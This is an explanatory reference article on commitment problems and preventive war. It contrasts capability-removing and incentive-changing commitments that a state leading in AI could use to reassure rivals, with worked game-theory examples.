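# Removing Capability or Changing Incentives: How a Leading AI State Can Bind Itself

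## Why a much stronger state struggles to make its promises believed

In international relations, a commitment is a pledge to do something or to refrain from doing it, such as defending an ally or leaving a border alone. A credible commitment is one that other states believe because keeping it will still be the promiser's best option, or its only option, when the time comes. No court or police force stands above governments to enforce these pledges, so when other states believe one, it is most often because of what the promiser would lose by breaking it.

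A state's promises are harder to believe when it expects to become far more powerful than everyone else, because its rivals will then be able to do little to punish it for breaking them. If they expect it to break its promises, they may prefer to start a preventive war, attacking while they still have a fair chance of winning because they expect to be weaker later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

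Some researchers and company leaders expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to make one country, possibly the United States, much stronger than its rivals. To reassure them, that country could give up the ability to break its promises, or it could ensure that breaking them would harm its own interests. Political scientists explained why an ordinary promise would not be enough long before anyone applied the argument to AI.

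### Shifting power as a cause of war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that fight could both have done better by agreeing on the outcome beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops sensible leaders from reaching such an agreement and gave two main answers. Leaders may conceal their strength or resolve and have reason to bluff about it, so each side misjudges the other. Or the states may know everything about each other and still fail to agree, because one of them cannot bind itself to the terms.

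Fearon's model of preventive war belongs to the case where nobody hides anything. Two states, A and B, divide something of value in every one of an endless series of periods. In each period A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period; it then rises to p₂ and stays there. From the second period on, A will demand as much as B will concede without fighting, and B can foresee this from the start. The most that A can do to keep the peace is to let B have the whole of the first period's prize. It cannot hand over the prizes of later periods in advance, because no one will be able to hold it to that promise once it is strong. B therefore attacks at once whenever

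δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one. In words, B attacks when it expects to lose a great deal of power and war is cheap by comparison.

In this model, B attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime from a stronger A, not because it expects A to invade it later. Neither state is mistaken about the other, and neither wants war for its own sake. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not then have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great bargaining leverage over the United States, which relied on oil. B also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, A's growth would give A no extra leverage, and B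 would have no reason to attack early.

The outbreak of the First World War illustrates this logic and its limits. German leaders in 1914 feared that as Russia's military power grew, it would press harder in the Balkans and threaten the internal stability of their ally Austria-Hungary, even if it never attacked either country. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but Fearon judges such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. In Fearon's reading, their fear of decline made them much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

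### A worked example

This example and its numbers were invented for this reference. One state is growing stronger and the other weaker. They have 1 unit of value to divide today and 3 to divide later, for a total of 4. The weakening state would win a war today with probability 0.5, and a later war with probability 0.1. Fighting at either time reduces its payoff by 0.2, and the winner takes everything that remains to be divided.

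If the weakening state fights today, it can expect 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 = 1.8. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it today is the full 1. A later war would be worth only 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the weakening state, so the rising state need offer it no more than 0.1 after today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, which is less than 1.8, so the weakening state attacks.

Now suppose the rising state could guarantee its rival a later share of 0.8. The table compares the three outcomes, assuming that the rising state also loses 0.2 in a war.

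| Outcome | Weakening state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 = 1.8 |
| Peace, no binding promise | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 2.9 = 2.9 |
| Peace, binding promise of 0.8 later | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0 + 2.2 = 2.2 |

With the guarantee, the weakening state does as well as it would by fighting, and slightly more would make it prefer peace. The rising state gets 2.2, which is 0.4 more than it would get from war. It would prefer 2.9, but its rival would fight rather than allow that. Without a way to bind itself, the rising state cannot get 2.2 either, because both states know today that once it is strong it could cut the promised 0.8 to 0.1, and its rival's best reply would be to accept. The rising state's freedom to break its word therefore leaves it worse off, which is why a strong state might want to bind itself.

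The figure of 0.1 assumes that the strong state drives the hardest bargain available. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a more generous limit. A state will never settle for less than it could secure by fighting, so the most it can credibly promise is everything there is to divide, minus what it could take by force. In the example, the rising state could later take 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 by force, so it can credibly promise at most 0.5. Even then, waiting is worth only 1.5 to the weakening state, and it still attacks.

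Powell concluded from this reasoning that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the example, what the rising state can secure by force grows from 1.8 to 2.5, a shift of 0.7, while the surplus is only the 0.4 that the two would spend on war. The pace of the shift matters as much as its size, because if the same loss of power came in many small steps, each step might be smaller than the surplus and the states could keep adjusting their bargain. Powell found the same mechanism where a first strike brings a large advantage, and where the thing in dispute, such as strategic high ground, is itself a source of power.

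Suppose that war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to go up by D. For states that care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war is D(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points meets the condition. If it would destroy half or more, no shift does, because D cannot be greater than 1. This leaves out anything a state might value above the stake itself, such as its own survival, but it helps show why nuclear weapons, which make war far more destructive, are so important in the argument about AI.

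Better information does not remove the problem. Powell gives the example of Britain in the late 1930s. Its leaders did not know at first how far Hitler's ambitions went, and as they learned more, they became more certain that he was an adversary they would rather fight than accommodate. Fearon notes, however, that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new power to avoid being attacked. He sees this motive in an old practice of European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains.

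### Whether AI could give a decisive advantage

The AI debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Neither exists yet. On some accounts, the first state to have such systems might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals with little loss to itself and keep doing so. The proposed routes to this advantage listed in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) include new offensive or defensive weapons, devastating cyber-attacks, and unusually skilled influence operations. A small initial lead might also grow into a large one, because AI systems can help to build their successors. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* relays a comparison with the Conquistadors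 and the Aztecs.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for superintelligence to give a state a decisive military advantage. It would have to increase military power extremely quickly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects or interfere before the leader benefited. It would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Both conditions closely fit Powell's account, because bargaining cannot accommodate such a sudden shift in power, and a rival that could no longer retaliate would have little left to bargain with.

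There are serious reasons to doubt that either condition would hold. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest think this would require meeting many technical conditions, and cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) among others who argue the same. The leader might need to find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, and a few surviving warheads could be enough to make the attempt fail.

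In September 2025 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a set of essays on these questions, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The contributors disagreed over whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all or would mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. Fearon, whose article on the causes of war had appeared thirty years earlier, doubted that it would alter the balance. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argued that a nuclear power could prevent its disarmament by using countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He also asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be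 hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

New ideas, however brilliant, also have to go through procurement and production before they change the military balance, and espionage might let rivals catch up soon after any breakthrough. Together, these objections make lasting, total dominance over a nuclear power look unlikely on present knowledge, though hardly anyone can claim to know what a superintelligence could do. They are weaker objections to the possibility of a smaller lead, which could still create a commitment problem. In Fearon's model, the weakening state goes to war because it expects worse terms in peacetime, and a country with a secure nuclear arsenal could still face much worse terms on trade, technology or disputed territory. Its arsenal reduces that loss and makes war more damaging, so the commitment problem is milder but remains.

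### Why a rival's belief is enough

A government decides whether to attack based on its beliefs, which may be uncertain or wrong. In the worked example, suppose the weakening state only suspects that its position will collapse. It believes that with probability q its chance of winning a later war will fall to 0.1, making its later share worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Otherwise its chance stays at 0.5 and its later share is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.3. Waiting then brings at most 1 + 0.1q + 1.3(1 − q) = 2.3 − 1.2q, which is less than the 1.8 from war when q is above about 0.42. A weakening state that thinks there is a 50% chance of collapse would therefore attack, even if the rising state's AI programme was never going to produce anything decisive.

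AI makes a rival's beliefs about a stronger state unusually hard to check. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often inaccurate. Rivals may also mistake a company's capability for the state's. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as evidence of American state capability. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on using AI "to achieve robust military superiority", and argue that public statements like this also give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

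### How likely a preventive war over AI is

Specialists disagree widely about how likely AI is to lead to war. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) at the high end of the range of estimates, and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six ways AI might lead to war, including shifts in the balance of power. They wrote in the title that it "probably won't", and RAND, in its summary, tells readers not to lose sleep over the possibility.

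Doubts that a state would attack to stop a rival's superintelligence programme rest on how leaders think as well as on what weapons can do. Rendall and colleagues set out many of these doubts in October 2026. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, so they may never be afraid enough to attack. An attack might also fail, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless from the outside. On this point, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. In Powell's terms, a nuclear war would destroy so much that almost no shift in power could justify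 starting one.

Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker need not start a nuclear war. It could use cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope that the fighting stayed limited because the other side would also want to avoid escalation. The attack would only have to destroy enough to remove the leader's advantage. It would have to come before the project was complete, because if a rival could still deter the leader afterwards, the leader's advantage would not be decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals believe they can still win.

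Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments are rational and well informed, but they don't try to prove either assumption. They argue that people who favour a race on those assumptions must also accept that the same assumptions imply a danger of war. This is a strong conditional argument, though they don't estimate how likely war is. Sceptics mostly dispute whether governments would ever see the situation in those terms. They could be right about today's leaders, but leaders who had watched an AI programme begin to improve itself might see it differently.

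Rendall and colleagues list reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over a rival's AI, but they take the possibility seriously. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently going through an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of self-improvement. They also describe a less direct route to war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute, so an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. This resembles Fearon's reading of 1914, in which fear of decline made leaders more willing to risk war over a dispute that had other causes. The indirect route seems more plausible because it does not require any government to start a war over AI alone. Rendall and colleagues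 stress how hard it is to predict what AGI and superintelligence will do to international relations.

The same uncertainty gives a leading state some room to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. The rival may also expect any lead to be temporary, so that a promise only has to hold until the rival catches up. A modest gain in confidence might then be enough to prevent an attack. In the worked example, a rival that lowers its estimated chance of collapse from 50 to 40 per cent no longer gains anything by going to war.

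## Removing an option and putting a price on it

In the worked example, the rising state can avoid a war by guaranteeing its rival a later share of 0.8. It could get rid of whatever would let it cut the share to 0.1, or it could keep those means and arrange that, if it made the cut, it would lose something worth more than the 0.7 it gained.

A capability-removing commitment leaves a state unable to do the forbidden thing until it has rebuilt the means. An incentive-changing commitment leaves the state able to do it, but the state would lose more by doing it. To judge a capability-removing commitment, a rival needs to know whether the means are really gone and how quickly the state could rebuild them. To judge an incentive-changing commitment, it needs to know how much the stronger state would lose, how likely the loss is, and how much that state's leaders would mind.

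### Burned bridges and forfeited bets

The economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this must expect it to fight. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which shaped much of the later writing on commitment between states.

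In one of the essay's examples, a man is buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and would not believe him if he simply claimed that $16,000 was his limit. Instead, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000, he would be $2,000 worse off than if he had not bought the house. The seller, who can see the bet, must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

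The buyer can still pay $17,000, so his commitment changes his incentives without removing the option, and its strength depends on the size of the forfeit. A bet of only $3,000 would let the seller hold out for almost $17,000. Schelling also noted that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party has reason to accept, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

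The essay also suggests that two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless, which removes the option. Neither country then has to wonder how large a penalty the other would accept to break the agreement, and there is no third party to buy off.

Schelling wrote mostly about threats and hard bargaining, in which people bind themselves to get better terms. He recognised that people also need to bind themselves to keep promises when an agreement leaves them with a reason to cheat. A company benefits from the "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a borrower they could not take to court. The problem is harder for a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, since the prisoner may go to the police. The prisoner cannot forget what he has seen, so he cannot remove the option of talking. But if he commits a crime in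 front of his captor, the captor can punish him for talking by revealing the crime.

### Ulysses and the mast

The philosopher Jon Elster took his best-known example of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. He could instead have promised the crew half his treasure if he ever steered towards the song, but once he heard it he would have wanted nothing else, and he would have paid. The ropes only had to hold until the ship was out of earshot.

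In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first part of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster observes that people normally want more options, so it is puzzling that anyone would discard options or impose penalties on themselves. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou draws the same distinction between eliminating alternatives and penalising them, but suggests that both may be needlessly roundabout, because a rational person can simply resolve to cooperate and then do so. That may be true of someone trying to control themselves, but it is less help to a state trying to reassure a rival, because the rival cannot see the resolve and must judge by what it can observe.

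### Four kinds of cost

The international relations literature has focused more on costs than on removing options. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send a costly signal, which is credible because a bluffer might not accept the cost. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will face later if they fail to follow through, such as anger from voters at home. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops.

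Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, uses "tying hands" more broadly than Fearon does. The term there covers both making a commitment impossible to break, as Ulysses's ropes did, and making the consequences of breaking it too severe, as when a politician would be embarrassed to back down. Fearon's sense covers only the second, in which the politician can still back down.

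Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two types differ in when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later. These two properties give four combinations, which Quek tested in survey experiments. The table lists them, with AI examples from a brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example for AI |
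|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment | Later | No | Continuing to account for the AI chips in data centres |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the state pays only if it breaks its word | Announcing an AI policy in public |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: the state can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

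Quek illustrates reducible costs with a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters cost money immediately but would save lives in a war, so carrying out a threat to fight would do the country less harm, and the threat becomes easier to believe. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to promises of restraint, where the up-front cost would work like a deposit that the state recovers by keeping its word.

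Only tied-hands and reducible costs can support a commitment that works by changing incentives. Sunk and instalment costs are the same whether the state keeps its promise or breaks it, so they do not change its incentives when it later has to choose. A rival may still learn something from them about the state's current motives.

Another weakness of instalments is that the state may be able to stop paying them. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building storage for the weapons at existing air bases costs about $384 million, and he estimates that maintaining one base costs about $260 million a year. The yearly payments can show that the United States means to defend its ally. But unless closing the base would cost even more than maintaining it, the United States could leave, so something else would have to make its promise to keep paying credible.

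Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. Mobilising troops costs money, exposes a leader to criticism for backing down, and improves the chance of winning. Yet none of the four kinds quite describes how scrapping a missile reassures a neighbour. Scrapping it has a sunk cost, but the neighbour feels safer because the missile is gone, and would feel just as safe if scrapping it had cost nothing.

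### Foreclosure guarantees

Patell and Guest distinguish "foreclosure guarantees" from costly signals, which include all four of Quek's kinds. Foreclosure guarantees are steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it had AI that would otherwise make this easy. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would not need to judge American intentions.

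They suggest two guarantees for AI. A capability guarantee would ensure that AI systems lack dangerous abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. A propensity guarantee would ensure that AI systems never use such abilities, even if their operators ask them to.

The propensity guarantee would be fragile with today's methods. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse requests, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A government with access to the weights could therefore recover the forbidden ability soon after deciding to.

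A capability guarantee would avoid that problem but would have to cover much more than the AI systems. AI that is good at science might help invent a weapon that works without AI, or help build a successor with the missing abilities. Patell and Guest think a guarantee broad enough to prevent this might also block a lot of useful research.

They regard foreclosure guarantees as an especially strong form of tying hands. But their definition covers actions that make an attack "difficult" as well as those that make it impossible. A large enough penalty also makes an attack difficult in one sense, so the two categories need a sharper boundary.

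### How soon could a leader who ignored every penalty act?

One way to tell whether a commitment removes a capability or only changes incentives is to imagine that the state's leader stops caring about every penalty, including disgrace, lost trade and prison. If the leader could then do the forbidden thing at once, the commitment only changed incentives. If the leader would first have to recover something, the commitment removed a capability, and the time needed to recover it is the rebuild time.

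The commitment should forbid an act, such as disarming a rival, rather than a particular tool, because a state can often replace one tool with another. If it scraps a missile but has others that can hit the same targets, its rebuild time is zero. Otherwise, the rebuild time is how long the quickest route back would take, which might be to buy or steal what it lacks, or to develop a different weapon that does the same job.

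Suppose a state would need 18 months to rebuild a capability it had given up. Its rivals would notice the work after 6 months and need another 9 to prepare a response, so they would be ready 3 months before the state finished. But if the state could hide the work for a year, they would be ready 3 months after it finished. Removal fully protects rivals only when rebuilding takes longer than noticing and responding.

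The condition for an incentive-changing commitment is different. Let G be what the state would gain by breaking its word, L what it would lose if the penalty followed, and p the chance that it would follow. A state that weighs its expected gains and losses will keep its word when

pL > G

When a promise depends on incentives, the rival has to estimate what breaking it would be worth to someone else, perhaps years in the future. If the capability has been removed, the rival mainly has to estimate how long it would take to build again.

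### Seven cases

The table applies the test to seven commitments that a state might make.

| Commitment | Could a leader who ignored penalties still act? | Rebuild time | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty pledge | Yes | None | Incentive-changing |
| Domestic law | Yes, if officials obey | None, or the time needed to change the law or replace the officials | Mostly incentive-changing |
| Destroyed weapon | No, unless another weapon would do | Time to make a new weapon or find a substitute | Capability-removing |
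| Coded lock, state holds the key | Yes | Time to enter the code | Neither, as far as rivals are concerned |
| Coded lock, others hold the key | Not immediately | Time to get the key, break the lock or replace the weapon | Capability-removing |
| Automatic penalty | Yes | None | Incentive-changing |
| Chips housed abroad | Yes, unless the act depends on the chips | Time to replace the computing power | Either |

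A treaty pledge does not change what an army can do, and the penalty for breaking it may be smaller than it looks. Reiter finds that all alliance treaties since 1945 contain flexible language, which gives members room to stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. Those treaties are promises to fight, but a government could write a similar loophole into a promise of restraint.

A law is harder to classify because it can bind some people in a state and not others. Schelling describes American negotiators who must work within limits set by Congress, which clearly will not meet in time to change them. This removes the negotiators' option of conceding more, but not the country's. Leaders can also interpret a law in their own favor. Patell and Guest give the example of the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them.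 The US government argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities". When a leader ignores every penalty, a law helps only if officials refuse to carry out illegal orders.

The protection gained by destroying a weapon depends on what survives. If the factory, designs, materials and engineers remain, the state may be able to replace the weapon quickly. Destroying the factory as well would make rebuilding take longer, perhaps by years, but the engineers would still know how to build the weapon.

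Many nuclear weapons already have coded locks, known as permissive action links, to prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. Patell and Guest point out that these locks constrain individuals, while the military as a whole can still launch. The locks take away a rogue officer's option to launch, but they don't protect a foreign rival that fears the government itself will order an attack, because the government holds the codes.

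Giving the key to somebody else would change this. Schelling mentions trucks with signs warning thieves that the driver does not control the alarm or lock. The sign protects the driver because a thief has only a few minutes, but a government would have the locked weapon on its own territory and could work on the lock for months. It could also build a copy without the lock, or put pressure on whoever held the key, much as the house seller could approach the man who had taken the bet. The rebuild time is the time the quickest of these methods would take.

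Some locks might open without a key-holder. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Sensors that detect the attack would replace the key. An operator who could feed them false evidence of an attack would effectively hold the key, so the shield would remove a capability only if its own side could not fool it. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace, might be harder to fool.

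Making a penalty automatic makes it more likely to follow, but does not prevent the act. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a partial example. Any party could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest imagine a much harsher mechanism, which would cut off power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. A leader who did not care about losing the data centres could strike anyway. The mechanism would remove a capability only if the power went off soon enough to stop the rest of the attack.

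Automatic mechanisms have practical problems too. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, which concerns promises between future AI systems, Leskelä notes that outsiders can easily understand a simple device that responds in a fixed way. But the device cannot adapt to events its designers did not foresee, and a clever enough agent may find a way around it. Leskelä's example is a Soviet system that could presumably launch a nuclear retaliation in response to sensor readings, with little human involvement. Reiter disputes this, maintaining that the system, known as Perimeter, never gave computers the power to start a nuclear war and left that decision with people.

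Housing chips abroad could either remove an option or only penalize using it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. If an attack depended on the chips throughout, this would stop it, and the rebuild time would be how long the United States needed to find the same computing power elsewhere. If the United States had already finished designing the weapons with the chips, losing them would only be a penalty.

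### Whether removal is only a very high price

A sceptic could say that there is only one kind of commitment. A state that destroys a weapon can always rebuild it by paying for a new factory and waiting, so removing a capability only makes it extremely expensive to regain. On this view, removal belongs at the far end of the same scale as fines and lost reputation. Patell and Guest lean towards this view when they class foreclosure guarantees as a strong form of tying hands, as does Reiter in grouping the impossible with the too costly.

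A penalty can prevent an act only if it changes the leader's mind beforehand. It fails if the leader is reckless, expects to escape punishment, or wants the prize more than anything the penalty could take away. Having to rebuild a capability can also deter a leader, but it delays even one who is not deterred. During that delay, other states can build up their own forces, form alliances or sabotage the work, and the leader may lose office at home.

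The sceptic still has a point, because money can shorten the rebuild time. A government that badly wants a weapon back can run several production lines at once and accept more waste, so the delay, like the force of a penalty, depends partly on how much the weapon is worth to it. But some steps, such as building a plant or testing a design, take a minimum amount of time at almost any price, and rivals can count on that minimum. The delay helps them only if they can detect the work and are still strong enough to respond. If a state could secretly restore a capability over a weekend, giving it up would protect rivals little more than a pledge would.

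Removal also carries a risk for the state that accepts it, which may later need the capability to defend itself. Reiter argues that governments usually avoid binding themselves because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war, and that when they do bind themselves, they do so as loosely as they can. His evidence concerns threats and promises to fight, which carry a different risk from promises of restraint. An incentive-changing commitment lets the state keep the capability, but its rivals then face the possibility that the state will use it against them.

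## How each kind holds up as one state pulls ahead

In the worked example, the rising state promised its rival 0.8 of the 3 units they would divide later. Whether it will have a reason to break that promise depends on how strong the rival is by then. A penalty that would restrain a state among near equals can be far too small once that state has pulled ahead. Growing power can also undo the removal of a capability by shortening the time the state needs to rebuild it.

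### What the rising state gains by breaking its word

Let q now stand for the weaker state's chance of winning a later war. The winner would take all 3 units and the war would cost the weaker state 0.2, so fighting would be worth 3q − 0.2 to it. If the rising state broke its promise, it would have to offer only that much, or nothing if 3q − 0.2 were negative. Its gain would be the promised share minus the new offer:

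0.8 − (3q − 0.2) = 1 − 3q

The gain cannot exceed 0.8, because the rising state cannot take back more than it promised.

| Weaker state's chance of winning a later war | What fighting would be worth to it | Rising state's gain from breaking its promise | Loss that would cancel the gain, if the loss were 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
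| 0.05 | Less than 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

When the chance is one in three, breaking the promise gains nothing, because the weaker state could get 0.8 by threatening to fight. Each further drop of ten percentage points in that chance adds 0.3 to the gain, until the gain reaches its ceiling.

Because there is a ceiling, a penalty could in principle work however weak the rival became. It would have to be certain to follow and take more than 0.8 from the rising state, a little over a quarter of everything at stake. But somebody must still be able to impose it. Patell and Guest warn that a state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system or care less how other countries treat it, and that other countries' penalties could then become negligible.

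Suppose, for illustration, that other countries could punish a broken promise by cutting off trade and arming the weaker state, and that the penalty to the rising state would be 2q. At q = 0.2, the penalty and the gain from breaking the promise are both 0.4. Below that, the gain exceeds the penalty and the promise no longer holds. At q = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and the gain is 0.7. Doubling the penalty to 4q would lower the breaking point only to about 0.14, because as q falls, the gain rises and the penalty shrinks.

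A limit on the rising state's own power could avoid this. If the limit kept the weaker state's chance at one in three or better, the rising state would gain nothing by breaking its word, even without a penalty. It would receive 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, the same as if it kept its promise at full strength, so in the example a state that means to keep its word loses nothing by accepting the limit. Real capabilities have other uses, such as defence against third countries, so a real state would give up something by accepting a limit.

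The threshold of one in three assumes that the rising state drives the hardest bargain it can. On Powell's more generous assumption, it concedes everything it could not take by force, which is 3q + 0.2. The promise of 0.8 then needs no penalty as long as the weaker state's chance is at least 0.2, and at q = 0.1 the rising state gains only 0.3 by breaking it. The limit can therefore be looser and the penalty smaller, but the gain from breaking the promise still rises as the gap between the states widens.

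### Evidence that strength makes assurances harder to believe

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power has opposite effects on the credibility of threats and assurances. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, so its threats are easier to believe. For the same reason, it will be more tempted to make new demands later, so its promise to stop after the first is harder to believe.

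They tested this in March 2018 with a nationally representative survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. Some read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. They then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely China was to do so even if the United States gave in.

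On a five-point scale, confidence in China's assurance was about 0.18 lower when China was the stronger side, while belief in its threat was about 0.40 higher. The effect on assurances is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. The survey measured power only by which side was stronger in one region, which is far from a decisive advantage. The respondents were members of the public, and Cebul and colleagues accept that the effects might be larger or smaller among officials but see no reason to expect a different direction.

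They also mention Libya. Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his early nuclear programme after American pressure in 2003, having repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. The United States arguably broke those assurances when it intervened against him in 2011. By then Libya had little with which to punish a broken promise, but a single case cannot show that this weakness was the reason.

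Alliances offer more evidence, though allies promise to fight rather than to hold back. Researchers have found that major powers are more likely than other states to violate alliance treaties, and that a change in a state's power since it signed a treaty strongly predicts failure to honour it. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), which covers 1816 to 2003, found that states kept these promises in war 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent in an earlier study.

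### How large a penalty has to be

In the appendices to their paper, Patell and Guest analyse promises of restraint as a game between a leading state and a rival. The leading state is either restrained, in which case it would gain nothing by dominating the rival, or aggressive, in which case it would gain an amount V_D. Only the leading state knows which it is. The game has three steps:

1. The leading state chooses a commitment of size m.
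2. The rival sees the commitment and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c.
3. If the rival waits, the leading state acquires a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is larger than c.

Suppose first that the commitment is a penalty, so that the leading state pays m only if it uses its advantage. An aggressive state will then hold back if

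m ≥ V_D

If the penalty is large enough to deter even an aggressive state from attacking once it has its advantage, both kinds of state will agree to it and keep their word. The rival can then safely wait without learning which kind it faces. If the penalty is smaller, an aggressive state can agree to it, wait until it has its advantage, and then pay the penalty and attack. The same condition applies to a deposit that the state recovers by keeping its word.

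Costs that the state bears whatever it does later cannot restrain it, and in Patell and Guest's game they don't help the rival judge its motives either. Suppose that domination is worth 10 to an aggressive state and that war would cost each side 3. The aggressive state will accept a cost of up to 13 to persuade its rival to wait, because if the rival waits, it gains the 10 and avoids losing the 3. A restrained state only avoids losing the 3, so it will accept a cost of at most 3. Any cost too high for the aggressive state would therefore be too high for the restrained one too. This holds whether the state bears the cost immediately or in instalments.

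Threats are different because a state that is determined to fight for something usually values it more than a bluffer does, so it will accept higher costs to show its determination. That helps explain why, in Quek's experiments, a high cost of any of his four kinds made a signal more credible. His theory, like Fearon's, mainly concerns states trying to show resolve. By contrast, among states trying to look harmless, the one that plans to attack has the most to gain.

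Patell and Guest find one exception, in which an aggressive state would reveal itself by refusing to be bound. The state would have to fear that its rival might catch up if it left its advantage unused, at least as much as it feared a war today. The penalty would also have to exceed the gain from domination by at least the cost of war, which means a penalty of 13 or more with the numbers above. The aggressive state would then prefer to fight now, and its rival would learn the truth through the war that the commitment was supposed to prevent.

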